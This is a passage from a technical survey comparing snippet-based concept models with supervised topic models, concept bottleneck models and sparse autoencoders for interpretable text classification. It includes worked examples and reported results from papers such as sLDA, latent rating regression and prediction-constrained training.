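Researchers first judged topic models mainly by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Jonathan Chang, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested whether people could also understand the topics. Their word intrusion test takes a topic's five most probable words and adds an intruder, a word improbable in this topic but probable in another. Given "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple" as the intruder, but if a topic makes no sense, they can only guess.

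One topic from *New York Times* articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants asked to find the word that didn't belong to the topic wrongly chose "taxis". Across three kinds of topic model, models that predicted unseen text better often had less understandable topics.

In a second test, topic intrusion, participants see the beginning of a document and four topics, and try to find the one topic to which the model assigns a low probability for that document. A version of this test would suit presence scores. Participants could read a review and pick out the concept that the model marked as absent.

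Because human tests are expensive, researchers turned to automatic coherence scores. The most common is normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two words i and j it is

log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / −log P(i, j)

where P(i) is the share of short text windows that contain word i, and P(i, j) is the share that contain both. Suppose "foam" occurs in 10% of windows, "head" in 20%, and both in 8%. The score is log 4 / −log 0.08, or about 0.55. If they occurred together in only 2% of windows, as expected by chance, it would be 0. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

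Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) found serious problems with this practice in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* None of the 40 papers on neural topic models they reviewed had systematically tested coherence with people. In their own comparison of three models, a neural model scored clearly highest on NPMI. People were better at finding intruders in that model's topics but rated LDA's topics higher. Even the best automatic scores indicated a difference between models about a fifth of the time when people saw none.

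Newer studies also find that coherence scores can disagree with human judgment. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) tested six topic models on articles about the philosophy of science, with philosophy students as participants. Top2Vec had the highest coherence, but the students found only 69% of its intruders, compared with 90% for BERTopic, which had the second-lowest coherence. The uncertainty for individual models was large, though. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026), which studies topics that change over time, finds that the relationship between coherence and human judgment varies widely between models and collections. Researchers still use coherence scores widely, according to *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026), which supplements them by having a language model do the rating and intrusion tasks.

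EDUCE's concept accuracy has a similar weakness, since it was high on DBpedia even with concepts like "starts with 'is a'".

A coherent topic can still score poorly on word intrusion. Hoyle and colleagues describe an LDA topic with the words "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market", "listed" and "broker". It comes from real estate listings in the *New York Times* and makes sense to anyone who knows that, but only 23% of participants found the intruder. Snippets would probably have helped, since a phrase from a listing shows how "taxes" and "bedroom" are related.

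In the crowd study of ConRAT, participants matched single snippets to a list of five aspects. This tested whether a snippet fit a name the researchers had already chosen, while word intrusion tests whether a theme is coherent without giving it a name, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

An intrusion test for snippets would be easy to run. Participants would see five snippets from one slot and one from another. They would need to be told, as Chang and colleagues told their participants, to attend to meaning and ignore grammar. Otherwise they could easily spot "bird of prey in" among snippets that start with "is a", and a nearly meaningless concept would pass the test.

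*ProxAnn* (2025) proposes a test closer to how people use topics. Participants see a topic's keywords and some of its documents, decide what category they represent, and then judge how well other documents fit it. The same test with snippets in place of keywords would show whether people can work out a concept without a list of names.

### When to use which

A topic model is the better choice when there is no label, or when the goal is to learn what a collection contains. Its uses, according to Blei and McAuliffe, include browsing and searching documents and measuring how similar they are. Because a topic model accounts for nearly all the words, it can also estimate how much of a collection each theme takes up. Prouteau and colleagues suggest choosing the number of topics, K, to fit the purpose, with perhaps 10 to 25 for an overview of a field and more for a narrow subject.

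Snippet concepts are more suitable than topics when a classifier assigns a label and someone needs to see which passages it used. For example, a hospital might sort complaints into urgent and routine. A topic model might find that a fifth of the text is about parking, which is useful to know even if parking has no bearing on urgency. A snippet model would be unlikely to learn a parking concept in that case, but it could show that it classified a particular complaint as urgent because of the words "given the wrong dose twice".

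The choice is less clear for someone who wants to know which themes generally go with urgent complaints, because a topic model trained on both the text and the labels could also identify those themes.

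## Does the difference remain when a topic model is trained to predict the label?

Topic models can learn from labels too. The best-known one that does is supervised LDA, or sLDA, which Blei and McAuliffe built by adding a step to LDA's imaginary procedure for writing a document. After drawing a topic for every word, and then the words themselves, the procedure draws the document's rating. For ratings on a continuous scale, the mean of that draw is

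η₁z̄₁ + η₂z̄₂ + … + η_K z̄_K

where z̄ₖ is the share of the document's words that came from topic k, and ηₖ is a learned coefficient, the same for every document. This is a weighted sum with one term per theme, as in EDUCE and ConRAT, so linear aggregation does not by itself separate snippet models from topic models.

Suppose sLDA has learned three topics from beer reviews, and a person has named the topics description, praise and complaint. Their coefficients are 3.8, 5.0 and 1.0 stars. The review of the hazy gold beer has nine words left after very common words are removed. If eight go to description and "fantastic" goes to praise, the predicted rating is 8/9 × 3.8 + 1/9 × 5.0, or 3.93 stars. If "terrible" replaces "fantastic" and goes to complaint, the rating is 3.49. Adding nine more descriptive words to the review shrinks the gap between the two ratings from 0.44 to 0.22 stars, because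 the topic shares have to add up to 1. ConRAT's total would change only if the extra words led the generator to pick different snippets.

Blei and McAuliffe used the shares z̄ instead of the underlying topic proportions θ so that a topic could affect the rating only if it also accounted for some of the words. With θ and enough topics, the model could reserve some topics for the rating and use the others for the words, which makes its predictions worse.

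Blei and McAuliffe tested sLDA on film reviews with star ratings and on amendments from two sessions of the US Senate. For each amendment, the model had to predict a position on the political spectrum, which they had estimated from the senators' votes. The table gives the predictive R², the share of the variation in unseen documents' labels that the predictions capture. The lasso is a linear regression on word frequencies that sets many of its coefficients to zero.

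| Collection | Documents | Lasso | sLDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5,006 | 0.426 | 0.432 |
| Amendments, 109th Senate | 288 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Amendments, 110th Senate | 213 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The difference on film reviews is negligible. The differences on amendments are larger, but they come from a few hundred documents, and each figure is the method's best result across several settings. sLDA also predicted better than a regression on plain LDA's topics. In a 12-topic model of the film reviews, "powerful" and "complex" were in a topic with a high positive coefficient, and "waste" and "unbearable" were in one with a strongly negative coefficient.

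### Hidden ratings for each aspect

An sLDA topic about aroma has the same coefficient whether the reviewer loved the smell or hated it. To distinguish the two, the model needs separate topics for good and bad aromas. EDUCE's concepts have the same limitation, but ConRAT's do not.

A method for hotel reviews comes closer to ConRAT. Wang, Lu and Zhai (2010), in *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis on Review Text Data*, assume that a reviewer first forms an opinion of each aspect, such as the room or the location, and then averages these opinions into an overall rating. Only the overall rating is known. Their method has two stages:

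1. A person supplies a few keywords per aspect, such as "room", "suite", "view" and "bed". The method assigns each sentence to the aspect whose keywords it contains most often, adds words that are typical of that aspect's sentences to the keywords, and repeats.
2. A model called latent rating regression computes a rating for each aspect from the words in its sentences, and combines these ratings into the overall one.

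For aspect i of a review, the second stage uses

sᵢ = βᵢ₁W₁ + βᵢ₂W₂ + …

overall rating ≈ α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α_K s_K

where Wⱼ is the relative frequency of word j in the sentences about aspect i, and βᵢⱼ is the learned sentiment of that word for that aspect. The weights α differ from review to review. They cannot be negative, and they add up to 1.

Suppose a reviewer's words imply 5 stars for value and 2 for the room, and the overall rating is 4. Weights of 2/3 for value and 1/3 for the room give this rating exactly, since 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 2 = 4. If another reviewer used the same words but gave 3 stars overall, the weights would be 1/3 and 2/3, which suggests this person cares more about the room. In practice the fit is looser, because the model also pulls each review's weights towards the average for the collection.

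Step by step, the two sums compare as follows:

| Step | Latent rating regression | ConRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Find the text for a theme | Keywords assign whole sentences | The generator picks one snippet |
| Judge that text | Add up word weights, with a separate list for each aspect | A recurrent network, shared by all concepts, reads the snippet |
| Leave out absent themes | No such step | Presence score |
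| Weight the theme | Separate weights for each review, adding up to 1 | One number per concept, the same for all reviews |
| Add up | Overall star rating | Scores for the labels, which a softmax turns into probabilities |

Each term in latent rating regression is easier to interpret because every word has its own weight. A reader can see that "view" raises a room's rating, while "carpet" and even "ok" lower it. ConRAT gives only a single number for a whole snippet. However, latent rating regression ignores word order, so "clean" still raises the rating in the phrase "not clean".

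The missing presence score was a problem because only 780 reviews mentioned all seven aspects. For their main test, Wang and colleagues therefore merged all the reviews of each hotel into one document, producing 1,850 documents.

The two sums also explain different things. ConRAT's sum shows how the model reached its prediction. Latent rating regression uses the reviewer's rating to estimate a review's weights, so its sum offers a hypothesis about why the reviewer chose that rating. Without a rating, it would have to use the average weights.

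TripAdvisor's reviewers also rate each aspect, so Wang and colleagues could check the hidden ratings. Within a hotel, the correlation between latent rating regression's aspect ratings and the real ones was 0.464. A standard regression model that treated the overall rating as the rating of every aspect reached 0.294, and one trained on the real aspect ratings reached 0.557. But latent rating regression had a worse mean squared error than the model that used the overall rating, 0.896 against 0.591.

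Wang and colleagues reply that squared error can favor predictions that fail to rank the aspects correctly. If the real aspect ratings are 3, 4 and 5, guessing 4 for all of them gives a mean squared error of 0.67, while guessing 2, 3 and 4 gives an error of 1 but gets the order right. That is a fair point, but the result also shows how hard it can be to beat the overall rating as a guess for every aspect. The tests of ConRAT did not include this baseline.

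### Finding the aspects without keywords

Strictly speaking, latent rating regression is not a topic model, since it does not model how the words arise. The next version by Wang, Lu and Zhai, presented in *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis without Aspect Keyword Supervision* (2011), does model this. It replaces the keywords with topics and fits the topics, the hidden ratings and the weights together. Training makes both the words and the overall ratings as probable as possible.

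They compared the learned topics with reference topics for TripAdvisor's seven aspects using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ.

| Number of topics | LDA | sLDA | Topics with hidden ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.7 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| 14 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 8.4 |
| 21 | 12.7 | 22.4 | 11.2 |

sLDA's topics are by far the furthest from the aspects, although sLDA learned from the ratings and LDA did not. Wang and colleagues explain that sLDA ties the rating directly to the topics, so its topics collect words of praise and complaint. A model with hidden ratings can keep a topic about rooms whether the reviewers liked them or not. The reference topics came from a version of LDA guided by 309 keywords, which probably favours plain LDA somewhat. That can hardly account for a gap this large between sLDA and the model with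 hidden ratings.

Their evidence for the weights is weaker. They grouped reviewers with similar weights and found that people in the same group gave the same hotel more similar overall ratings than reviewers in general did. But the model infers the weights partly from those overall ratings, and most reviewers in the collection had written only one review, so the similar ratings could have produced the similar weights.

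### Two hundred words against one label

sLDA and the 2011 model both try to explain the words and the rating at once, and a review has many words but only one rating. The cost of a word or a label is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. A word with a probability of about 1 in 1,100 costs 7 nats, so a review of 200 such words costs 1,400. A positive or negative label costs 0.69 nats if the model can only guess, and nothing if the model is certain and correct. Perfect label predictions would therefore save at most 0.69 nats per review. Making every word 0.35% more probable would save just as much.

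The gain from predicting star ratings is also small. If ratings follow a normal distribution, raising R² from 0 to the 0.432 that sLDA reached on film reviews increases the log-likelihood of the ratings by about 0.28 nats per review.

The formula that sLDA uses to assign words to topics shows the same imbalance. During training, the rating adds approximately

ηₖ × (rating − current prediction) / (N × variance)

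to the log score of topic k for each word, where N is the number of words. Take a review of 200 words, a variance of 1 and a prediction that is one star too low. The rating then favours the praise topic over the complaint topic by (5 − 1)/200 = 0.02, which raises the odds by 2%. If a word is ten times as probable in one topic as in the other, the word itself changes the odds by a factor of ten.

Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models*, call this problem cardinality mismatch. A shorter companion paper, *Prediction-Constrained Topic Models for Antidepressant Recommendation* (Hughes, Hope and colleagues, 2017), goes further, arguing that correct statistical inference in sLDA essentially ignores the label. It cites a survey of clinical prediction tasks in which sLDA with many topics was no better than plain LDA. It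 also notes that the conflict exists only because the model is wrong about how documents arise. If the words came from topics that also determined the label, plain LDA would find those topics.

sLDA does not always ignore the label. Blei and McAuliffe got better predictions from sLDA than from plain LDA, and in the hotel experiment the ratings seem to have changed sLDA's topics a great deal. The label's term in the loss is small, but it can still decide between sets of topics that explain the words about equally well.

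### Why repeating the label is not enough

Counting each label many times, as if the reviewer had written it down 200 times, gives it more weight, but Hughes and colleagues show that this can strengthen the link from the label to the topics instead of the link from the words to the label. In training, the model infers a document's topics from its words and its label together. It could learn to assign "gold" to the praise topic in positive reviews and to the complaint topic in negative ones, which would fit the training labels very well. A new review has no label, so the model would have no basis for choosing between the two topics.

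Their smallest example uses six points instead of text. The points lie at 1 through 6 on a line, and those at 2, 4 and 5 are positive. A model has to describe them with two bell curves and predict each point's label from the curve it probably belongs to. When the labels are heavily repeated, one curve takes the three positive points and the other takes the three negative ones. These curves overlap so much that the model gets two of the six points wrong when it sees only their positions. A better solution puts a narrow curve over 4 and 5 and a wide one over the rest, and gets only the point at 2 wrong. Repeating the labels even more often does not lead the model to this solution.

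ConRAT avoids this problem because its generator never receives the label, during or after training, though it can still infer the label from the review.

A more radical remedy is to drop the words from the loss and train the topics only to predict the label. Hughes and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind, BP-sLDA. It often predicted well, but its topics fit the words of new documents poorly and were hard to interpret.

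### Training with a limit on prediction errors

Prediction-constrained training, the proposal of Hughes and colleagues, looks for the topics that explain the words best among those that predict the labels well enough. In practice, it minimizes

−log p(words) − λ · log p(label | words)

added up over all documents. The important part is p(label | words). The model has to infer the topic proportions from the words alone and then predict the label from them, exactly as it would for a new document. With λ = 1, the formula reduces to the usual joint training. Hughes and colleagues recommend a λ of about the number of words in an average document, or more if the words and the labels pull the topics in different directions. With λ = 200, a guessed label in the example above costs 139 nats instead of 0.69, against 1,400 for the words.

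Their largest experiment used the health records of 64,431 patients with major depression. Each record is a list of codes for diagnoses, procedures and medicines, which the model treats as words. The task was to predict which of ten antidepressants had worked. Another experiment used Yelp reviews of 23,159 restaurants to predict seven attributes, such as whether a restaurant delivers. The table gives the average AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

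| Method | Restaurants | Antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LDA, then regression | 0.867 | 0.599 |
| Prediction-constrained | 0.879 | 0.635 |
| Label only (BP-sLDA) | 0.885 | 0.630 |
| Logistic regression on the words | 0.896 | 0.592 |

The gains over plain LDA are modest, and on the restaurant reviews a simple regression on the words is still the best predictor. All four methods predict antidepressants poorly. The stronger reason to use prediction-constrained training is the topics it learns. With 100 topics on the restaurant reviews, it modeled the words of new documents better than BP-sLDA did, by more than 0.4 nats per word.

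The model's topic with the highest coefficient for the drug bupropion was almost entirely about migraine, while BP-sLDA's equivalent topic mixed an antidepressant, a cyst and an antibiotic. In the companion paper, a topic that covered routine preventive care and vaccinations under plain LDA shifted during training towards long appointments with counselling. These are selected examples, and Hughes and colleagues report no systematic test with human readers. Training took many hours and repeated random starts, and one of the restaurant models still got stuck at a poor solution.

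### A separate place for irrelevant words

Even with a large λ, the topics have to explain words like "film" and "plot", which are of little use for predicting a rating. *Prediction Focused Topic Models via Feature Selection* (Ren, Kunes and Doshi-Velez, 2020) adds one extra topic for such words. Each word in the vocabulary belongs either to the ordinary topics or to the extra one, and only the ordinary topics affect the prediction. The setting p is the prior probability that a word is relevant. Lowering p reduces the weight on explaining words with the ordinary topics, so it works somewhat like raising λ.

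They compared this model with sLDA and prediction-constrained training on film reviews, Yelp reviews, and the records of autistic patients, some of whom also had epilepsy. For the reviews, the prediction error is the root mean squared error on ratings, which run from 1 to 10 for films and from 1 to 5 for Yelp. For epilepsy, the table gives the AUC.

| Model | Films: coherence | Error | Yelp: coherence | Error | Epilepsy: coherence | AUC |
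|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sLDA | 0.36 | 1.68 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.41 | 0.590 |
| Prediction-constrained | 0.49 | 1.30 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 2.18 | 0.701 |
| Prediction-focused | 1.99 | 1.31 | 3.26 | 0.95 | 2.64 | 0.748 |

Both newer models predict clearly better than sLDA, which supports the argument that ordinary joint training gives the label too little influence. The extra topic barely changes the predictions for films and restaurants but makes the topics much more coherent. Some of the coherence scores exceed 1, the NPMI maximum for a single pair of words, so Ren and colleagues must have combined the pairs on a different scale. The words themselves are also fairly convincing, which matters because coherence scores can disagree with human judgment. For films, the topic with the highest coefficient begins "brilliant, rare, perfectly, true, oscar", and the one with the lowest begins "awful,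 stupid, gags, dumb, dull". sLDA's best topic begins "motion, way, love, performance".

The best models kept only 5% to 20% of the words as relevant. These words are close to a list of words for praise and a list for blame. Such lists help predict a rating, but a reader can't tell from them whether the reviewer was praising the acting or the script. A snippet can show both what the reviewer is discussing and their opinion of it.

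### What still separates snippets from topics

The 2011 hotel study gives the best evidence that the unit of text matters. Its model assigned topics word by word, and "nice" could belong to almost any aspect. Wang and colleagues therefore used the learned topics to label whole sentences, then applied latent rating regression to the labeled sentences. In a test on merged hotel reviews, with keywords guiding the topics in both versions, the mean squared error of the aspect ratings fell from 1.589 to 0.947, and their correlation with the real ratings within a hotel rose from 0.197 to 0.445. The change did not improve the ranking of hotels on each aspect.

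A topic model can therefore gain some of the advantage of snippets by working with sentences, but none of the supervised topic models described here does so during training. In the model of Ren and colleagues, a word is either relevant or irrelevant across the whole collection, whereas ConRAT can select a word in one phrase and leave it out in another.

A topic model trained to predict the label also still has to explain the remaining words, though this requirement is weaker. In Ren and colleagues' model, the extra topic has to account for every word that the ordinary topics leave out. *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement. It gives each label its own topic, so that readers can see which words go with "biochemistry", for example, and uses a fixed background distribution to account for common words. The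 model still has to reconstruct each document's word counts. With only the labels "positive" and "negative", it would have two topics and could not divide a verdict into aspects.

Some topic models are not trained to reconstruct a document's words. BP-sLDA is one, and *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) trains another to reproduce a language model's suggestions for the document's theme instead. With ConRAT, a reader can point to ten words and say that the final step used nothing else. This isn't possible with BP-sLDA, because it still infers the topic proportions from all the words in its vocabulary, even though its loss leaves them out.

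A topic model describes the text as well as predicting the label. It measures how much space each theme takes up and can estimate how probable a new document's words are. It can also learn from documents without labels. Blei and McAuliffe note that for sLDA this only requires leaving out the rating's terms wherever a rating is missing.

The imbalance between words and labels gets worse when most of the data is unlabelled. Hughes and colleagues show this with 5,000 artificial data points, of which only 150 had labels. Prediction-constrained training could still find a solution with almost no errors, but it needed a very large λ. Repeating the labels led to a solution that described the data well but predicted badly. ConRAT's penalties and its imitation of the teacher do not require labels, so it could probably use unlabelled reviews too, but Antognini and Faltings did not try this.

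Topic models do poorly on small collections of documents, with or without labels. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) finds them unreliable in this setting and uses a large language model to describe the themes instead. Those themes can include sentiment and other features that a distribution over words does not capture, but they lack a topic's exact mathematical definition.

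## Do the concepts have to be snippets of the text?

EDUCE and ConRAT define a concept by the snippets that fill its slot. Two other kinds of concept can be inputs to a simple, readable predictor in much the same way. One is a question in plain words, such as "What does the review say about the aroma?", which a language model answers with a score. The other is a direction in a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

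### Concepts stated in words

The first kind goes back to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which dealt with images. A network g predicts a list of concepts that people have named in advance, and a function f predicts the label from this list alone:

prediction = f(g(x))

The list is the bottleneck, because all the information f receives about the input x passes through it. For an X-ray of a knee, the concepts might include the space in the joint and bony growths on the femur, and the label might be the severity of the disease. The training data contains a label for each concept, so g can be trained to predict the named concepts. A doctor can correct a concept that g got wrong and see how the prediction changes.

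Labeling concepts by hand is expensive. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, left this work to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model. Their Text Bottleneck Models build the list over 30 rounds, starting with no concepts:

1. Find training texts that have similar concept scores but that the current model predicts badly.
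2. Show these texts to GPT-4, which proposes a concept that could tell them apart. It also writes a question, a set of possible answers and a guide for choosing between them.
3. Have GPT-4 answer the question for each text and quote a snippet in support. A positive answer counts as +1, a negative one as −1, and anything else as 0.
4. Fit a linear or logistic regression with one weight per concept, and keep the new concept only if predictions improve.

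In one of their examples, a three-star restaurant review praises the food and atmosphere but complains about the short menu, while a five-star review praises all three. If the only concepts are food and atmosphere, both reviews score +1 on each, so the regression predicts the same rating for both. Adding a "Menu Variety" concept allows it to predict different ratings.

On three collections of sentiment data, the method averaged 89.6% accuracy. GPT-4 reached 84.0% when it predicted the labels directly, given ten examples, and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached 90.0%. On six other tasks, such as sorting news or patents, the method averaged 74.5%, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4 and 82.3% for GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues suspect that some of these tasks can't be broken down into concepts whose contributions are summed. For instance, whether a claim is false may depend on when someone made it, which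 a sum can't express.

They also had crowd workers answer the same questions as GPT-4. For the typical concept, the answers agreed 89% of the time in restaurant reviews but only 55% of the time in fake news, partly because of concepts like "Fact Checking", which GPT-4 tried to judge without outside sources. Current language models would probably do better.

The quoted snippets look like ConRAT's, but they aren't used in the prediction. GPT-4 reads the whole review before it answers, and the regression uses only the score. The snippets would be used if one call picked the quote and a second call scored the concept from that quote alone. Ludan and colleagues did not try this, and the first call could still pick a quote to fit an answer it had already reached.

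### Leakage

Leakage means that a concept's score carries information about the label that the concept's name does not account for. In the simplest case, the concept restates the task. Three members of Ludan's team reviewed the concepts for six of their data sets and judged 15% leaky in this sense and 25% redundant. On Yelp reviews, the concept "Customer Recommendation" greatly reduced the prediction error. But asking whether a reviewer recommends a restaurant is almost the same as asking for the star rating, so a large weight on this concept explains very little.

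Small differences in a concept's score can also leak the label. Suppose a network trains on the concept "mentions the aroma" and on the overall label at the same time. For reviews that mention the aroma, it could output 0.95 if the review is positive and 0.90 if it is negative. Both scores are close to the correct answer of 1, so the concept loss is small (0.05 and 0.11). But a predictor that computes σ(200 × (score − 0.925)) turns them into probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for "positive". It can therefore infer the label with near certainty from a score that is supposed to show only whether the review mentions the aroma.

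How much room there is for this depends on the training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* compares three procedures:

- **Independent.** f learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately.
- **Sequential.** g learns first, and f then learns from g's outputs.
- **Joint.** f and g learn together, so the label loss also changes the concepts.

Joint training encourages leakage most directly. According to Sinha and Zhang, earlier research found that it causes leakage even when the concepts are explicitly decorrelated. With independent training, f is not trained on g's decimal outputs, so it cannot learn to decode them.

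Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the decimals. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both rounded and unrounded scores on photographs of birds, with 112 concepts such as wing color. With unrounded instead of rounded scores, concept accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.5% and label accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2%. The much larger gain in label accuracy may be a sign of leakage. It may also be legitimate, since a score of 0.6 instead of 0.99 indicates to the predictor that the concept is uncertain. EDUCE's presence scores have no decimals, but combinations of them can still encode a label.

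It is safer to measure the concepts with a model that never trains on the label. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace each image with a caption written by a language model and train a classifier on the captions alone. They describe this as free of leakage by construction. Text Bottleneck Models similarly use GPT-4 to measure the concepts. Its weights stay fixed, so it can't learn to hide extra information for the regression in its measurements.

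But a fixed model can still let the overall tone of a text influence its scores. An enthusiastic review that never mentions prices might get +1 for "Value for Money". Sinha and Zhang describe a test in which researchers covered the part of a picture that showed a concept, and the models still gave that concept a score. One could run the same test on text by deleting every sentence about prices and asking the question again.

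### Cheaper ways to score concepts

Text Bottleneck Models need a separate call to a language model for every concept in every text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) avoids this. It asks ChatGPT for concepts that go with each label, then uses a sentence-embedding model to measure how similar each training text is to each concept. A language model learns to reproduce these similarities in a concept layer, and a linear layer predicts the label from them.

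Before training the concept layer, the method corrects the similarities by setting them to zero if they are negative or if the concept belongs to a different label from the text's. For example, if "slow service" is a concept for negative reviews, a positive review that mentions slow service has its score for that concept set to zero. The concept layer therefore learns to score "slow service" low in positive reviews, even when they mention it. This builds the label into the concepts, which is leakage by the definition above, and makes the explanation least reliable for mixed reviews.

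*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues) uses a small language model to label the concepts, without human labels or a large model. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) has no stated list of concepts. It learns them inside a language model, at several layers, so the meaning of each concept again has to be worked out.

### CLARITY: selecting words first, then concepts

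Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability*, try to combine selected words with a concept bottleneck. Their model, CLARITY, works in four steps:

1. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, reads the text and produces a vector for each token (a word or part of a word).
2. A selector gives each token a score and keeps those above zero. The score depends on the size of the token's vector and on how strongly the loss responds to it.
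3. A concept mapper averages the vectors of the selected tokens and computes between 50 and 200 concept scores, each from 0 to 1.
4. A classifier predicts the label from the concept scores.

The loss adds three penalties to the usual one for wrong labels. The first counts the switches in the mask, like the penalty of Lei and colleagues. The second favors selecting about 20% of the tokens and activating few concepts. The third pushes the concepts' weight vectors towards right angles with one another.

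CLARITY's explanations are less specific than ConRAT's. It selects one set of words for all the concepts, so a reader can't tell which words activated which concept. The concepts have numbers instead of names, and the model learns them without concept labels. As with MARE, words outside the selection can also affect the prediction, because they influence the selected tokens' vectors. An optional connection passes a summary of the whole text directly to the classifier. Bailleux and colleagues don't say whether they used it for their main results. They also don't explain how the selector works on new texts, where the loss is unknown because there is no label.

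CLARITY was tested on AG News, DBpedia, restaurant reviews (CEBaB and Yelp) and sentences from film reviews (SST-2). The table gives accuracy in percent. CB-LLM is the method from *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, and C³M is another interpretable model.

| Model | AG News | DBpedia | CEBaB | Yelp | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, not interpretable | 91.0 | 99.4 | 78.9 | 96.2 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
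| C³M | 91.5 | 99.5 | 79.3 | 95.8 | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| CLARITY | 90.6 | 99.3 | 78.4 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| CB-LLM | 90.0 | 99.3 | 76.5 | 95.0 | 89.5 | 90.1 |

CLARITY is only slightly less accurate than BERT, which is almost twice as large as DistilBERT. EDUCE was less accurate on both AG News and DBpedia, but it used a much older kind of network and only ten binary scores. However, some of CLARITY's figures are inconsistent. Its training curves show 94% to 95% accuracy on AG News validation data, well above the 90.6% in the table.

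The selected words are a reasonable but incomplete summary of what the model uses. Given only those words, CLARITY made the same prediction as with the full text 88% of the time on average. When the prediction changed, the most common reason (42% of cases) was that the model had relied on context that the selected words did not capture. On SST-2, where sentences average about 19 words, CLARITY selected about 16 tokens per sentence, so it kept most of each sentence instead of the intended fifth.

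The concepts themselves are a bigger problem. In an appendix, Bailleux and colleagues report that the ten most active concepts switched on in exactly the same 20 texts. They also took five texts and set individual concepts to 0 or 1. In four of the texts, the probability of "positive" stayed close to 1 whichever concept they changed, and in the fifth it stayed close to 0. In restaurant reviews, Concept 12 had an activation of 0.87 to 0.88 for food, service, ambience and noise. They concede that the concepts may work as a group vote on the label, which would make each one less meaningful.

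The penalty on weight vectors does not prevent this, because concepts with very different weights can still respond to the same texts. For example, two concepts with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but if the averaged vector is (3, 3) for positive reviews and (−3, −3) for negative ones, both concepts score 0.95 in every positive review and 0.05 in every negative one. ConRAT's overlap penalty at least makes its concepts use different words.

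### Directions in a language model's activations

Instead of building a new classifier, one can look for concepts inside an existing one. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a language model's activations from a small number of units. If h is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

and learns to make ĥ as close to h as possible. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. An older version keeps all the entries but adds a penalty on their sum, known as an L1 penalty. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one unit, and the unit's entry in z says how much of that direction to add.

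The autoencoder usually has more units than there are activations, so a few units can describe each token. For example, suppose h has only two numbers and the autoencoder has three units with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild h = (2.4, 3.2) by adding 2.4 of the first direction and 3.2 of the second, or by using 4 of the third alone. The second solution is better under both versions of the autoencoder because it uses one unit instead of two and its total is 4 instead of 5.6. The hope is that a unit that often suffices by itself stands for something a person can recognize.

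*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a BERT model that classifies AG News stories. The model has 768 activations per token, and the autoencoder has 6,144 units, of which eight can be active at once. The paper's tool, SAEfarer, shows the snippets that activate a unit most strongly, along with the true and predicted labels of their stories. A user can search for units that are often active when the model misclassifies a technology story as business. One unit responds to sports statistics and is strongly associated with correct predictions of "Sports".

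Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each spent half an hour exploring the model with SAEfarer. They found the rankings helpful, but some doubted the autoencoder's quality, partly because some units made no sense to them. Several also wanted to see the whole story, because the snippet alone did not always show what a unit was responding to. A unit's activation depends on the rest of the story too, so copying a snippet into the tool's test box may not activate the unit in the same way. SAEfarer's snippets therefore show where a unit was active, whereas a ConRAT snippet contains all the words that the predictor receives for that concept.

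A related method, HypotheSAEs, explains a data set instead of a classifier. Kerrigan and colleagues describe it as using a sparse autoencoder's units to propose plain-language statements about how texts relate to a target variable, such as their label.

### Training the autoencoder with a classifier

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns whatever helps it rebuild the activations, much of which may have nothing to do with the label. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) therefore train the autoencoder together with a small classifier. Their method, ClassifSAE, uses the activations of a single token that summarizes the sentence. The classifier receives only some of the autoencoder's units and learns to predict the label the language model chose, whether or not it is correct. This encourages the autoencoder to gather the relevant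 concepts in those units and use the others for the rest of the reconstruction. A penalty also limits how many sentences can activate any one unit, since some units would otherwise respond to a very large part of the collection.

To check a unit's influence, Le Bail and colleagues remove it from the reconstruction, pass the result through the rest of the language model and see whether the prediction changes. They report averages over all sentences and over only those that activate the unit. The two averages can differ greatly for rare concepts. If a unit for computer security is active in 2% of news stories and removing it changes the prediction for half of them, the average is 1% over all stories but 50% over those that activate it.

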